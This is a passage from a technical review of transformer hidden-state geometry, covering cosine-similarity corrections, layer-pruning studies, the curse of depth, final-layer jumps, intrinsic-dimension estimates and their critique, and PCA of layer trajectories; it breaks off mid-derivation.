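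We can separate the two kinds of similarity by treating a state as the sum of a part common to all texts, a part common to one prompt and a part specific to the token. If these parts are at right angles and all states have equal length, the average cosine between prompts is the first part's share of the squared length, and the average cosine within a prompt is the combined share of the first two. Subtracting the first average from the second gives the prompt part's share. This works only if both averages come from the same kinds of tokens, so we can't subtract Schulte and Rügamer's figures from those of the other study.

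### Choosing a correction

| Comparison | Suitable correction | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Two tokens at one layer | Standardise each coordinate, then take the cosine | Estimate means and spreads from a large sample, not from the few tokens of one text |
| One word's occurrences, followed across layers | Standardise each layer separately, or divide the adjusted self-similarity by $1-b$ | Subtracting the mean makes the average cosine of random words nearly 0, so report the uncorrected average too |
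| Whole prompts, by their last token | Subtract the mean over prompts | Prompts that end in the same word or full stop look alike for that reason |
| An average or PCA over many tokens | Leave out the first token and any others with massive activations | Scaling all vectors to length 1 also works if length doesn't matter |
| One token at two layers | Apply the same transformation to both layers, and report the uncorrected angle as well | Standardising each layer separately removes any movement that all tokens share |

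For any of these comparisons, a quick check is to remove the largest contributing coordinate and see whether the result survives.

The check matters most when comparing the same token at two layers, because the residual stream carries a large coordinate from one layer to the next. Suppose A and B in the earlier example were one token's states before and after a group of layers. The angular distance between them is 0.13, so the layers would seem to have barely changed the state's direction. Without the fifth coordinate, the distance is 0.48, almost a right angle.

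## Removing the layers that barely turn the representation

If a token's hidden state points in almost the same direction before and after a group of layers, the model might work just as well without those layers. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues tested this in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* by deleting such groups. Llama-2-70B could lose almost half of its 80 layers before its score on a standard knowledge test collapsed. But removing any layers lowered its score on arithmetic word problems.

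### Choosing a block and deleting it

After a deletion, the next remaining layer receives the state that would have entered the deleted layers. If this state is close to the one it would normally receive, the layer's update should hardly change. Gromov and colleagues also expected deep layers to be safer to delete, because an error introduced early passes through more layers.

Their procedure has four steps:

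1. Choose the number of layers to remove, n.
2. For every block of n consecutive layers, calculate the angular distance between the last token's states before and after the block, averaged over many texts.
3. Delete the block with the smallest average and connect the layers on either side of it.
4. Optionally retrain the model for a short time, which they call healing.

To heal the pruned model, they stored its weights at 4-bit precision, froze them, and trained small added matrices in the feed-forward networks for 5,000 steps on web text. Each experiment ran on a single graphics processor.

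In most models, the smallest distances were between deep layers, while blocks that included the very last layer had the largest distances or nearly so. After deletion and healing, the researchers tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions about school and professional subjects. With four options per question, guessing scores 25%. The unpruned Llama-2-70B scored about 69%. As the share of deleted layers grew, scores stayed nearly flat and then dropped suddenly to chance:

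| Models | Layers | Share deleted when MMLU drops to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B | 32, 40 and 80 | About 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | About 35% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | About 25% |
| Qwen 7B and 14B | 32 and 40 | About 20% |

Gromov and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that needs no measurement. They deleted the deepest layers but kept the last one. Without healing, this quickly ruined the model. With healing, it did about as well as choosing layers by angular distance on MMLU, on a reading test and on predicting web text. Angular distance is therefore a useful guide for deleting layers without retraining, but with retraining it has little advantage over the simpler rule.

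### A score for each layer

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score layers one at a time. Their Block Influence averages over all tokens of a sample of books:

$$\text{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(h_{\ell-1}, h_\ell)\right]$$

They delete the layers with the lowest scores, which needn't be neighbours, and don't retrain.

For a single token, Block Influence and angular distance always agree on which of two layers turns it more, but they weight the turns differently. A turn of 45 degrees counts as 0.29 in Block Influence and 0.25 in angular distance, while a turn of 5.7 degrees counts as 0.005 in Block Influence and 0.03 in angular distance. The average Block Influence therefore depends more on the few tokens that turn a lot than the average angular distance does. Scoring layers one at a time also misses their combined effect, which the distance across a whole block of layers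 includes. Ten layers that each turn a state by 5 degrees can turn it by 50 degrees in total, or their turns can cancel out.

Men and colleagues removed 9 of 32 layers from Llama-2-7B and 10 of 40 from Llama-2-13B:

| Test | 7B, full | 7B, pruned | 13B, full | 13B, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.4 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 54.7 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions on a text) | 71.6 | 74.7 | 82.4 | 62.5 |
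| HellaSwag (choosing the likely continuation) | 71.3 | 53.0 | 74.8 | 66.6 |
| CommonSenseQA | 64.6 | 48.0 | 66.9 | 58.6 |
| XSum (writing summaries) | 19.4 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
| Average of 13 tests | 47.8 | 41.2 | 55.1 | 50.5 |

(The paper's introduction gives 52.2 instead of 54.7 for the pruned 13B model on MMLU.)

The average scores, 86% and 92% of the full models', overstate how much performance the pruned models keep. The full 7B model scored 33.0 on a test with three possible answers and 50.0 on one with two, which is no better than guessing, so pruning could hardly lower those scores. The pruned 13B model scored 62.5 on BoolQ, about what a model would get by answering "yes" every time.

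### Which abilities survive

MMLU is especially insensitive to the damage caused by removing layers. When Men and colleagues removed nine layers from a compressed version of Llama-2-7B, its MMLU score went from 43.2 to 43.4, while its perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8. The model was far worse at predicting text but answered about as many questions correctly. To get an MMLU question right, it only has to rank the correct letter above three others, whereas perplexity depends on the probability it gives to every token.

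Gromov and colleagues found a similar mismatch after healing. The loss on web text, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose slowly and steadily as they removed more layers, even at the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed.

They then tested a pruned Llama-2-70B on three further tasks. Deleting any layers lowered scores on HellaSwag and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. Scores on MMLU stayed flat at first, even when the model had to write out its reasoning before answering. They tentatively concluded that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge, and that output length doesn't determine how sensitive a task is to layer deletion.

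The MMLU result is weak evidence about reasoning. The full model scored only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning, against 69% without, so the written reasoning wasn't helping it. HellaSwag is also ambiguous, because the usual evaluation compares the probabilities a model gives to whole endings. A general loss of precision in predicting words could lower that score without any loss of reasoning. GSM8K is the best evidence for the paper's conclusion.

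The collapse of the XSum score in the smaller ShortGPT model shows that non-mathematical writing can fail too. Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate as the model generates text. They measured these scores without retraining, so their result doesn't directly contradict the result for written reasoning in a healed model. When they replaced the deleted layers with small networks and retrained, the XSum score rose only from 0.7 to 4.9.

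### Why late layers turn the state less

An update of fixed length turns a long state less than a short one. This matters in GPT-2, LLaMA and other models that normalise each layer's input but not the residual stream, because the normalisation means that a longer state doesn't by itself produce a longer update. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives that the variance of the stream in such a model grows in proportion to the number of layers, while the variance of each layer's output stays constant. Later layers therefore have less effect on the result.

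*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) has a shorter version of the argument. Suppose each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. The cross terms average out, so after $L$ layers

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|h_L\|^2\right] = L$$

and the state has a length of about $\sqrt{L}$. Another update of length 1 at a right angle turns it by $\arctan(1/\sqrt{L})$, which is 45 degrees after one layer, 14 degrees after 16 and 5.7 degrees after 100. To overwrite the state, the next layer would need an update about as long as the state itself.

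Men and colleagues prove a similar result for untrained networks and take it as a reason deep layers may be redundant. But a small turn can have a large effect on the prediction. In a LLaMA-type model whose states have 4,096 coordinates, the final normalisation scales each state to a length of 64 (ignoring the learned factor for each coordinate). A turn of 5.7 degrees then moves the state 6.4 units sideways. If the output vectors of two candidate words differ by a vector of length 1 in that direction, the gap between their scores changes by 6.4, and the ratio of their probabilities changes by a factor of nearly 600. Real updates won't usually line up so well with the difference between two words, but we can't tell from the angle whether they do.

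Trained models also partly compensate by making longer updates. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) found that the outputs of the feed-forward networks in 11 models grew longer with depth and peaked in the final layers. *Learning in Compact Spaces* suggests that the learned scaling factors in each layer's input normalisation make these outputs so long.

Researchers call the weak contribution of late layers the curse of depth. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) trained models of the same width but different depths. The deeper models had a larger variance in the last layer and used their layers less effectively. One proposed remedy multiplies the normalised input of layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ so that the residual stream grows more slowly. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that this remedy did not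 improve the use of depth on three diagnostics, but that models that started shallow and gained layers during training used their depth more.

*LayerRoPE* (2026) trained models with up to 512 layers. The standard design, with normalised inputs, stopped improving after 256 layers and got worse at 512. Models with the $1/\sqrt{\ell}$ remedy got worse beyond 96. The paper's method, which widens the residual stream instead of damping it, reached the lowest loss at every depth. These experiments test whether training a deeper model is worthwhile, not whether a trained model can do without some of its layers. A model may learn to rely on a layer even if a shallower model could have learned to do equally well.

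### What happens when layers are deleted, swapped or repeated

Lad and colleagues deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining. The changed models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy, except when the change involved the ends of the network. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in all models, and swapping the last two layers was catastrophic in Pythia but not in GPT-2. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than deleting. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had earlier found that only the first layer was crucial and deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

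From these results and several other measurements, Lad and colleagues propose four stages:

- **Joining tokens.** The first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers goes mostly to nearby tokens.
- **Building features.** Up to about the middle, the model works out properties of the text. Reading off a provisional prediction at these layers, by applying the output layer to the intermediate state, shows little progress towards the final answer.
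- **Forming the prediction.** In the second half, feed-forward neurons that promote particular words become common, peaking around 85% of the way through.
- **Sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that suppress words outnumber those that promote them.

Deleting and swapping layers separates only three regions: a fragile start, a robust middle and, in some models, a fragile end. The boundary between the second and third stages comes from the provisional predictions and the neuron counts. Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative and the boundaries fuzzy.

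In some models, the early layers may be fragile for another reason. In Llama-2-7B, the massive activations at the first token appear at layer 2, and setting them to zero makes the model useless. Deleting that layer might do damage because it removes these constant activations, which would have nothing to do with joining tokens.

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) deleted and rearranged much larger groups of middle layers, mainly in Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. The cosine similarity between hidden states was high throughout the middle of the network, and Llama-2-7B also tolerated skipping or switching single layers there. Both results suggest that the middle layers work in a shared space, so one layer can use the output of another that doesn't normally precede it.

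But the layers don't all do the same thing in this space. When Sun, Pickett and colleagues replaced the middle layers with copies of the centre layer, scores quickly fell to chance, which was much worse than deleting them. If the middle layers were idle, replacing them with copies of another idle layer should have made no difference. The repeated layer pushed the states out of the shared space. From worst to best, the main variants ranked as follows:

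1. Repeat the centre layer in place of the others.
2. Delete the layers.
3. Run them side by side on the same input and average the results.
4. Run them in reverse order.
5. Run them in random order, or run them side by side several times in a loop.

Reversing the layers did less harm than deleting them, so they contribute something useful even in the wrong order. Order mattered most for GSM8K and for ARC, a set of science exam questions. In one example, a model running the layers side by side set up the right calculation for the price of three sets of clothes, then got the multiplication wrong. Sun, Pickett and colleagues conclude that layer order matters more for reasoning than for tasks such as HellaSwag, which they say mainly require understanding meaning. Gromov and colleagues count HellaSwag as reasoning, so the two studies agree more about GSM8K than about reasoning in general.

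Lad and colleagues suspect that the middle layers are robust because each contributes a little to the same prediction. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) uses a similar idea to explain the benefit of depth, attributing an inverse relation between loss and depth to the similarity of most layers. Averaging would produce such a relation, because the mean of $L$ independent estimates with equal noise has an expected squared error proportional to $1/L$. Doubling the number of layers would halve that part of the error, and removing one layer of many would raise it only slightly, even though every layer contributes. The evidence here that layers are similar comes from the angles between states and between updates described earlier, which give only indirect evidence of what removing a layer would do.

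### When distance picks the wrong layer

*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared two ways of choosing which layers to delete. One uses CKA to measure the similarity between representations. The other swaps two layers and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. On Qwen3-8B, deleting layer 7, chosen using CKA, raised perplexity by 9.6%, while deleting layer 17, chosen using the swap test, raised it by 2.5%. Deleting three layers raised perplexity by 24.3% with CKA and 10.2% with the swap test.

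Output tests can also give conflicting results. In a second test, Garcia copied one layer's weights into another layer's place, so one ran twice and the other not at all. On Qwen3-8B, deleting layers chosen by this test harmed the model much more than deleting those chosen by the swap test, but on Llama-3.1-8B the two tests did equally well. The study tested removal directly, though it used CKA rather than the angle. *FinerCut* (2024), another pruning method, also compares the model's outputs, and considers Euclidean and statistical distances alongside the angular distance, which ignores length.

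Moumen, Sun and Woodland (2026) show in *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* that the angle itself can be misleading. They studied speech systems in which an audio network passes its output to a language model, which writes the transcript. They selected blocks by angular distance, deleted them and retrained parts of the system. They could remove at most 43.8% of the language model's layers for Llama-3.1-8B, 28.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and only 6.3% for Llama-3.2-1B without raising the word error rate by more than a quarter on any test set.

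The angles were almost the same for text and speech, so text alone was enough to choose the layers. The same blocks could also be removed for speech translation. Removing 32.1% of Qwen2.5-7B's layers lowered its French-to-English score from 39.0 to 36.1 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation.

However, fine-tuning the language model Qwen2.5-7B on speech reduced the average distance across the deleted blocks from 0.35 to 0.32, which should have made them safer to delete, but the share of layers that could be removed dropped from 28.6% to 17.9%. Moumen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the layers depend on each other in ways the angle doesn't capture. The criterion may explain a little of the drop, because a limit of 25% allows fewer additional errors for a model that made fewer to begin with. A distance of 0.35 is an angle of 63 degrees, so these blocks didn't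 leave the state nearly unchanged, even though they turned it less than other blocks of the same size.

### The jump at the final layer

The last layer usually turns the state much more than the layers before it. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, measure each layer's displacement as

$$\Psi_\ell = \frac{1-\cos(h_{\ell-1},h_\ell)}{2}$$

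which is half the Block Influence when averaged over the same tokens. Their jump rate is the increase in displacement from the second-last layer to the last, multiplied by 100. A rate of 10 or more counts as large.

Four of eight open models reached a rate of 10 at the final layer. Another had a rate of 0.48, but its displacement had already risen one layer earlier. In models with published training checkpoints, the jump grew steadily during training, from 1.0 to 11.2 in Pythia-1B and from 4.9 to 10.3 in OLMo-7B. The number of training steps seems to matter more than the amount of text. Two small models trained on the same 100 billion tokens had rates of 1.93 after 20,000 large steps and 7.24 after 200,000 small ones.

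Shibata and colleagues suspect that the last layer has to compensate for middle layers that do too little. Another explanation is that the last layer's function is to convert the state into a form from which the output layer can select a word. Deletion tests by Men and colleagues support this second explanation. Removing the last layer of Llama-2-7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only its feed-forward network raised perplexity to 12.35, while removing only its attention left it almost unchanged at 7.65. Men and colleagues conclude that this feed-forward network is effectively part of the output classifier.

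LayerSkip, a version of Llama also trained to predict words from its intermediate layers, is hard to reconcile with that explanation. It still has a jump, although its earlier states should already be in a form the output layer can use. If the software saves the last state after the final normalisation, part of the jump could also come from that step, because multiplying each coordinate by its own learned factor changes the vector's direction.

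To suppress the jump, Shibata and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. Penalising only the last layer's displacement moved the jump to the second-last layer, so they penalised all layers, with weights that increase towards the end. Llama-type models with 170 million, 1 billion and 3.4 billion parameters did better on language tasks when trained this way. The gain shows that the penalty can help training, but the claim that the middle layers were underused is based on their small displacement and on earlier pruning studies. A test of this claim would be to delete the same middle layers from models trained with and without the penalty. If the penalty makes these layers contribute more, deleting them should reduce performance more in the model trained with it.

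## How many dimensions the representations fill at each depth

The angles used in pruning measure how far a layer turns a state, but not the number of independent ways in which the states at that layer differ. Llama-3-8B represents every token with 4,096 coordinates, but these needn't vary independently. If one coordinate always equals the sum of two others, the cloud of states has one dimension fewer, and each further dependency removes another. The number left is the cloud's intrinsic dimension, the smallest number of coordinates that can locate a point within it. Estimates for language models are usually in the tens. In most models they rise in the early layers, peak and then fall, though researchers disagree about what this curve measures.

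### Two ways to count

The first count starts from PCA. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the cloud along its $i$-th principal component, the participation ratio is

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

Four equal variances give a participation ratio of 4. Variances of 9, 1, 1 and 1 give 144/84 = 1.7, because one direction accounts for most of the spread. Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-I*, also calculate the effective rank, which is less dominated by the largest variance. It is the exponential of the entropy of the variance shares, and it equals 2.3 for the same unequal variances. Both measures are sensitive to outliers. In the earlier example, where the first token's massive activations account for 93% of the squared lengths in a passage, the participation ratio is about 1.2 regardless of how the other tokens are arranged.

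The second count, an estimator called TwoNN, uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its two nearest neighbours. It assumes that the points are evenly spread at that scale. The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions grows as $r^d$, so the chance that the first neighbour lies less than half as far away as the second is $1/2^d$. That is one in four on a plane and one in 1,024 in ten dimensions. In general,

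$$P(r_2/r_1 > m) = m^{-d}$$

and the average of $\log(r_2/r_1)$ is $1/d$. For $N$ points, the estimate is therefore

$$\hat{d} = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log(r_{i2}/r_{i1})}$$

If the mean logarithm is 0.1, the second neighbour is typically about 10% farther away than the first, and the estimate is 10 dimensions. A mean of 0.5 gives 2 dimensions.

Very close neighbours may differ mostly by noise, which adds spurious dimensions, and distant neighbours may lie around a bend in the cloud. A generalisation called GRIDE therefore compares the distances to the $k$-th and $2k$-th neighbours, and the user looks for a range of $k$ where the estimate is stable.

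The TwoNN estimate can be far lower than the participation ratio when the points lie on a curve. Take the curve with coordinates $\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t$ and so on up to $\cos 10t, \sin 10t$. A single number, $t$, locates any point on it, so a dense sample has a TwoNN estimate of about 1. But its participation ratio is 20, because the 20 coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The TwoNN estimate can also be the higher of the two. A ten-dimensional cloud with a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in each of the others has a participation ratio of 1.2, although its TwoNN estimate would approach 10 with enough points.

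### Expansion and compression in protein and image models

In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied ESM-2, a Transformer that restores missing amino acids in a protein, and iGPT, a Transformer that predicts an image pixel by pixel. They averaged the states of all tokens in a sequence, so each protein or image became one point per layer, and then applied TwoNN to the points in each layer.

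| Model | Peak in the small, medium and large version | After the peak | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2 (proteins) | About 20, 25 and 32 | Long plateau at 5 to 7 | Rises back towards the value at the input |
| iGPT (images) | About 25, 28 and 32 | About 22 at 40% of the depth | Second, lower peak in the two larger versions |

They also measured neighbour overlap, the average share of a point's $k$ nearest neighbours that it keeps from one layer to another. In ESM-2, consecutive layers shared only about half of their neighbours in the first 40% of the network, but over 90% on the plateau in the larger models. In iGPT, the overlap rose more gradually, from about 0.7 to 0.9, and dropped again in the last layers. An overlap of 0.9 isn't surprising, since consecutive layers share most of the residual stream, but 0.5 means each of the early ESM-2 layers substantially rearranges the proteins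 relative to one another.

To locate semantic information, Valeriani and colleagues measured the share of each point's neighbours that had the same label. For proteins, the label was a family relationship that is hard to recognise from the amino-acid sequence. The share was about 0.8 on the plateau and only 0.4 in the last hidden layer. For images from 300 categories, it peaked at about 40% of the depth, at 0.15, 0.27 and 0.35 in the three iGPT models, compared with 0.003 for random neighbours. They therefore suggest picking the layer at the dip after the first peak in dimension when no labels are available. This wouldn't work for the smallest iGPT, where the dimension has no second peak and so no dip between peaks.

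Preliminary evidence on text comes from Llama-2-70B. Across its layers, the dimension of the representations of sentences from film reviews had three peaks and two dips. Neighbouring representations most often shared the same sentiment at the first dip, 30% of the way through the network.

### The peak in language models

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, tested five 32-layer language models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and OPT-6.7B. They took 50,000 sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks from each of three text collections and recorded the last token's state at every layer. Using GRIDE to estimate intrinsic dimension, they found a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it came later, roughly from layer 17 to 23. All five models had a second peak near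 the end, which was as high as the first only in OLMo. Pythia models with 2.8 and 12 billion parameters had a similar main peak, and it was higher in larger models.

Shuffling the words of each collection before cutting it into sequences kept the dimension low at every layer. The peak was also absent from untrained models and grew as Pythia trained, so it depends on both training and word order. The shuffling test is weakened by how Cheng and colleagues chose $k$. They did so by eye, sometimes with very different values for ordinary and shuffled text (64 and 16 for Llama on Wikipedia). This is unlikely to explain the result, because ordinary text also had the higher peak on a collection of novels, where they used the same $k$ for both kinds of text with Pythia and OPT.

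As the peak began, sentence length and the presence of particular words became harder to predict from the states, although accuracy for word presence partly recovered afterwards. Probes for swapped words, implausible words and reversed clauses reached or approached their best accuracy within the peak. The accuracy of linear classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments also levelled off there and stayed high in later layers.

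Cheng and colleagues compared models using information imbalance. For each sequence, they found the nearest neighbour in one model's layer and ranked that neighbour by distance in another model's layer. They then averaged these ranks and scaled the result so that 0 means the first layer's neighbours are also close in the second, and 1 means they are no closer than random. Peak layers of different models predicted each other's neighbours well, but often better in one direction. Pythia and OPT, which had the highest peaks, predicted the other models' neighbours better than the other models predicted theirs.

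The link to next-word prediction is weaker. An earlier peak went with lower surprisal, the average negative log probability of the actual next token (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.01). A higher peak also tended to go with lower surprisal, but this could be chance (−0.46, p = 0.09). Each correlation uses 15 data points from five models on three text collections, so the points aren't independent. OPT's unusually late peak could also account for much of the first result.

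Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, found that layers with higher intrinsic dimension were also better at predicting people's brain responses to language. The first of their two phases, in which the model composes the meaning of the text, took up fewer layers as training continued.

### Is meaning richest at the peak or after it?

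Valeriani and colleagues found the most semantic information at the dip in dimension after the peak, while Cheng and colleagues found that it appears during the peak. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of this conflict to method, since Valeriani and colleagues averaged over tokens and checked neighbours, whereas they themselves used last tokens and trained probes.

The difference between neighbour tests and probes could explain most of it. Suppose two groups of states differ by 2 units along one direction, and the states within each group have a variance of 1 in each of 100 directions. The best linear probe classifies 84% of them correctly. But the average squared distance between two states is 200 within a group and 204 between groups, so a state's nearest neighbours are a poor guide to its group. If later layers remove the variation in 95 of the other directions, the probe's accuracy stays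 at 84%, while the average squared distances fall to 10 and 14. A neighbour test would find much more group information after this compression, even though a probe could extract just as much before it. Running both tests on the same states would show whether this happens in real models.

### The tokens of a single prompt

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* measures the dimension of the cloud formed by all the tokens of one text. It used 2,244 texts, cut to 1,024 tokens each, and four of the models that Cheng and colleagues had studied. The dimension again peaked in the early to middle layers, but at around ten, compared with the roughly 40 that is typical for a cloud of last tokens from many texts.

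Here, though, shuffling the tokens raised the peak. Replacing words with random ones also raised it, measurably even when only 10% of the words had changed. The study's explanation is that tokens in a coherent text share meaning and so vary together, while last tokens from unrelated texts have little in common. This accounts well for the rise within a text and the higher dimension across texts, but it doesn't explain why shuffling lowers the dimension across texts. Perhaps the model can extract many distinguishing features from a coherent text and only a few from a shuffled one.

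Texts with a higher dimension also had higher surprisal, in all four models and from the early layers on. This comparison is between texts, so it is compatible with the tendency for models with higher peaks to predict better. The study supports the link with a simplified case in which next-token probabilities are spread uniformly over all possible distributions on $D$ words. Their expected entropy is then about $\log D - 0.42$ for large $D$, so more dimensions mean more uncertainty. Real probabilities aren't distributed this way. Repetition could also contribute to the correlation, since a repetitive text is easy to predict and contains fewer distinct tokens.

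In the study, a linear classifier trained on the dimension at each layer detected malicious prompts with 90% to 94% accuracy on three datasets of long prompts, compared with 53% to 80% for Llama Guard, a model trained for this purpose. In one dataset, however, the harmless examples came from a general text collection, so the classifier may have learned to distinguish prompts from documents. On another, its accuracy was only 59% to 68% for prompts of 100 to 500 tokens.

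### The case against the estimates

Schulte and Rügamer accept these curves as measurements but deny that they show the intrinsic dimension. Their first objection is that the estimates are too low in high dimensions, and increasingly so as the true dimension grows. The estimators assume even spacing, which requires close neighbours, but in 40 dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, times as many points. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts* tested this assumption and found roughly constant density among a token's 20 nearest neighbours, but it tested tokens from one text, not last tokens from many texts.

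Researchers usually reply that the estimates are lower bounds and that only the shape of the curve matters. This assumes that the bias is similar at every layer, and Schulte and Rügamer's second objection is that the bias can't be similar. Nearly all neural network layers are Lipschitz maps, which increase the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor (standard attention is Lipschitz only for bounded inputs). Such a map can stretch or bend a line but can't turn it into a surface, so the true dimension can never rise from one layer to the next. Because the estimates do rise, the shape of their curve must be wrong too.

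This argument has a gap for last tokens, because the theorem assumes that a layer calculates each new point only from the corresponding old one, while a last token's new state also depends on the earlier tokens. In LLaMA, which adds no position vector, the last tokens of 10,000 prompts that end in a full stop all start at the same point, but can be at 10,000 different points after the first attention step. The theorem limits the dimension of the complete set of token states, but last tokens alone, or averages over tokens, can gain dimensions.

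A third objection is that a language model's vocabulary is finite, so the possible prompts of finite length form a countable set, and so do their states. Mathematically, any countable set of points has dimension zero, so the true dimension of the states would be zero at every layer.

This is correct when dimension is defined as a limit at ever smaller distances, but the estimators measure it at the distance between sampled points. A fine square grid of points has dimension zero, yet a sample from it looks two-dimensional at any scale larger than the grid's spacing. Scale also matters for the second objection. If we sample 1,000 points from a strip 1 unit long and 0.0001 wide, TwoNN returns about 1, because the width is smaller than the gaps between points. A layer that widens the strip to 1 unit raises the estimate to about 2, although the strip was already two-dimensional. The rising curves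 could therefore fairly describe how many directions matter at the scale of the sample, but they don't show the intrinsic dimension in the sense that the theorems use.

### What drives the curve instead

To find the cause, Schulte and Rügamer examined the same last-token states of Llama, Mistral and Pythia that they had used to measure cosines between prompts. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which moved their ratio closer to 1 and raised the estimate. For example, if the first two neighbours of every point are at distances of 1.0 and 1.2, the TwoNN estimate is 5.5. Adding 2 to both distances raises it to 15.5. In later layers, the distances to far neighbours grew slightly faster than those to near ones, so the estimate fell.

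Neither the number of coordinates nor the average cosine between prompts explains this growth, since the first is constant and the second hardly changes with depth. The states did get longer as the distances grew, but length alone can't explain the rise in the estimate, because multiplying every state by 3 also multiplies every distance by 3 and leaves the ratios between distances unchanged. The states must also spread into more directions.

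The entropy of the variance shares, which is the logarithm of the effective rank, supports this. It rose in the early layers and fell in the later ones, much like the GRIDE estimates, including in image networks. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the curves probably reflect how evenly the variance is distributed over linear directions. They show this resemblance empirically and leave a theoretical connection to future work. The two kinds of count can differ, as the curved line shows.

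PCA-based dimension counts don't always decrease in the later layers either. Kapil and Upla trained a small 12-layer image classifier and found that effective rank was generally higher in deeper layers and highest in the final state of the classification token. That last comparison is between 1,000 classification tokens and sets of 197,000 tokens of all kinds, so the choice of tokens may explain part of the difference.

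### Which findings survive

The critique doesn't affect the probe results of Cheng and colleagues, since a probe's accuracy doesn't depend on any estimate of dimension. It also doesn't affect neighbour overlap or information imbalance, which compare which points are close without any assumption about the space between them. The differences between ordinary and shuffled text, and between trained and untrained models, also remain, but as differences in how the states spread out. We can no longer read an estimate of 40 as 40 independent features, or a rise from 10 to 40 as proof that the layers created 30 new ones.

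All of these neighbour measures use Euclidean distance, which a few large coordinates can dominate, as Timkey and van Schijndel found in GPT-2's middle layers. The critique doesn't address this problem. Cheng and colleagues took their states directly from the residual stream, where such coordinates have their full size. Repeating the measurements on standardised states would show whether the peak reflects the whole representation or mainly a few coordinates.

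## All layers in one picture: GPT-2, LLaMA and LLaVA against a random walk

Projecting the states of every layer onto the same axes lets us follow a token's path through the layers in one picture. Ning and colleagues drew such pictures of GPT-2 and LLaMA with PCA. *Towards Understanding How Knowledge Evolves in Large Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used t-SNE to do the same for LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images. The layers appear in order in both studies, but both methods also show the steps of a random walk in order, even though each step goes in a new random direction. The order alone is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything.

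### Six vectors per block

Ning and colleagues ran 128 passages of 1,024 tokens through GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens through LLaMA-7B, the longest inputs each model accepts. In every block, they saved six vectors per token:

1. the normalised input of the attention step
2. the output of the attention step
3. the residual stream after the model has added that output
4. the normalised input of the feed-forward network
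5. the output of the feed-forward network
6. the residual stream after the model has added that output.

For LLaMA, they then used PCA to reduce the 4,096 coordinates to 512, which saves memory. The paper calls the other model GPT-2 Large, with 774 million parameters, but numbers its blocks from 0 to 11. GPT-2 Large has 36 blocks and the smallest GPT-2 has 12, so either the name or the numbering is wrong.

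To plot the layers, Ning and colleagues scaled every vector to length 1, left out the first token and did not centre the data. They fitted the axes to individual vectors and then averaged, over passages in one picture and over positions in the other. If the passages are independent, averaging over 128 of them reduces the random spread between passages to about an eleventh, and averaging over 64 to an eighth. Groups that look clearly separated in such a picture may therefore overlap heavily when single tokens are plotted.

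The averages move across the picture from layer to layer in both models. In GPT-2, the positions within each layer also form a wavy line. Ning and colleagues describe a clear progression but don't measure it or compare it with anything. Since neighbouring layers share most of their terms, we need to know what the picture would look like if the layers' updates were unrelated.

### What PCA makes of a random walk

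Moore and Ahmed (2017), in *High Dimensional Random Walks Can Appear Low Dimensional*, worked this out for the evolution of an influenza virus, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, for the weights of a network during training. The mathematics applies equally to a state that passes through layers. Let each state be the previous one plus a random step:

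$$x_t = x_{t-1} + \xi_t$$

If the space has far more dimensions than the walk has steps, independent steps are almost exactly at right angles to each other. If we scale each step to length 1, the squared distance between two states is the number of steps between them.

To run PCA on $n$ such states, subtract their mean and fill a table $A$ with the dot products between all pairs of centred states. The eigenvalues of $A$ are proportional to the variances along the PCA axes, and its eigenvectors give each state's position on those axes. $A$ itself is messy, but its inverse is simple (ignoring the one direction that centring removes). It has 2 on the diagonal, except for a 1 in the first and last places, and −1 on either side of the diagonal. Applied to a list of numbers $v$, it replaces each entry away from the ends with

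$$2v_t - v_{t-1} - v_{t+1}$$

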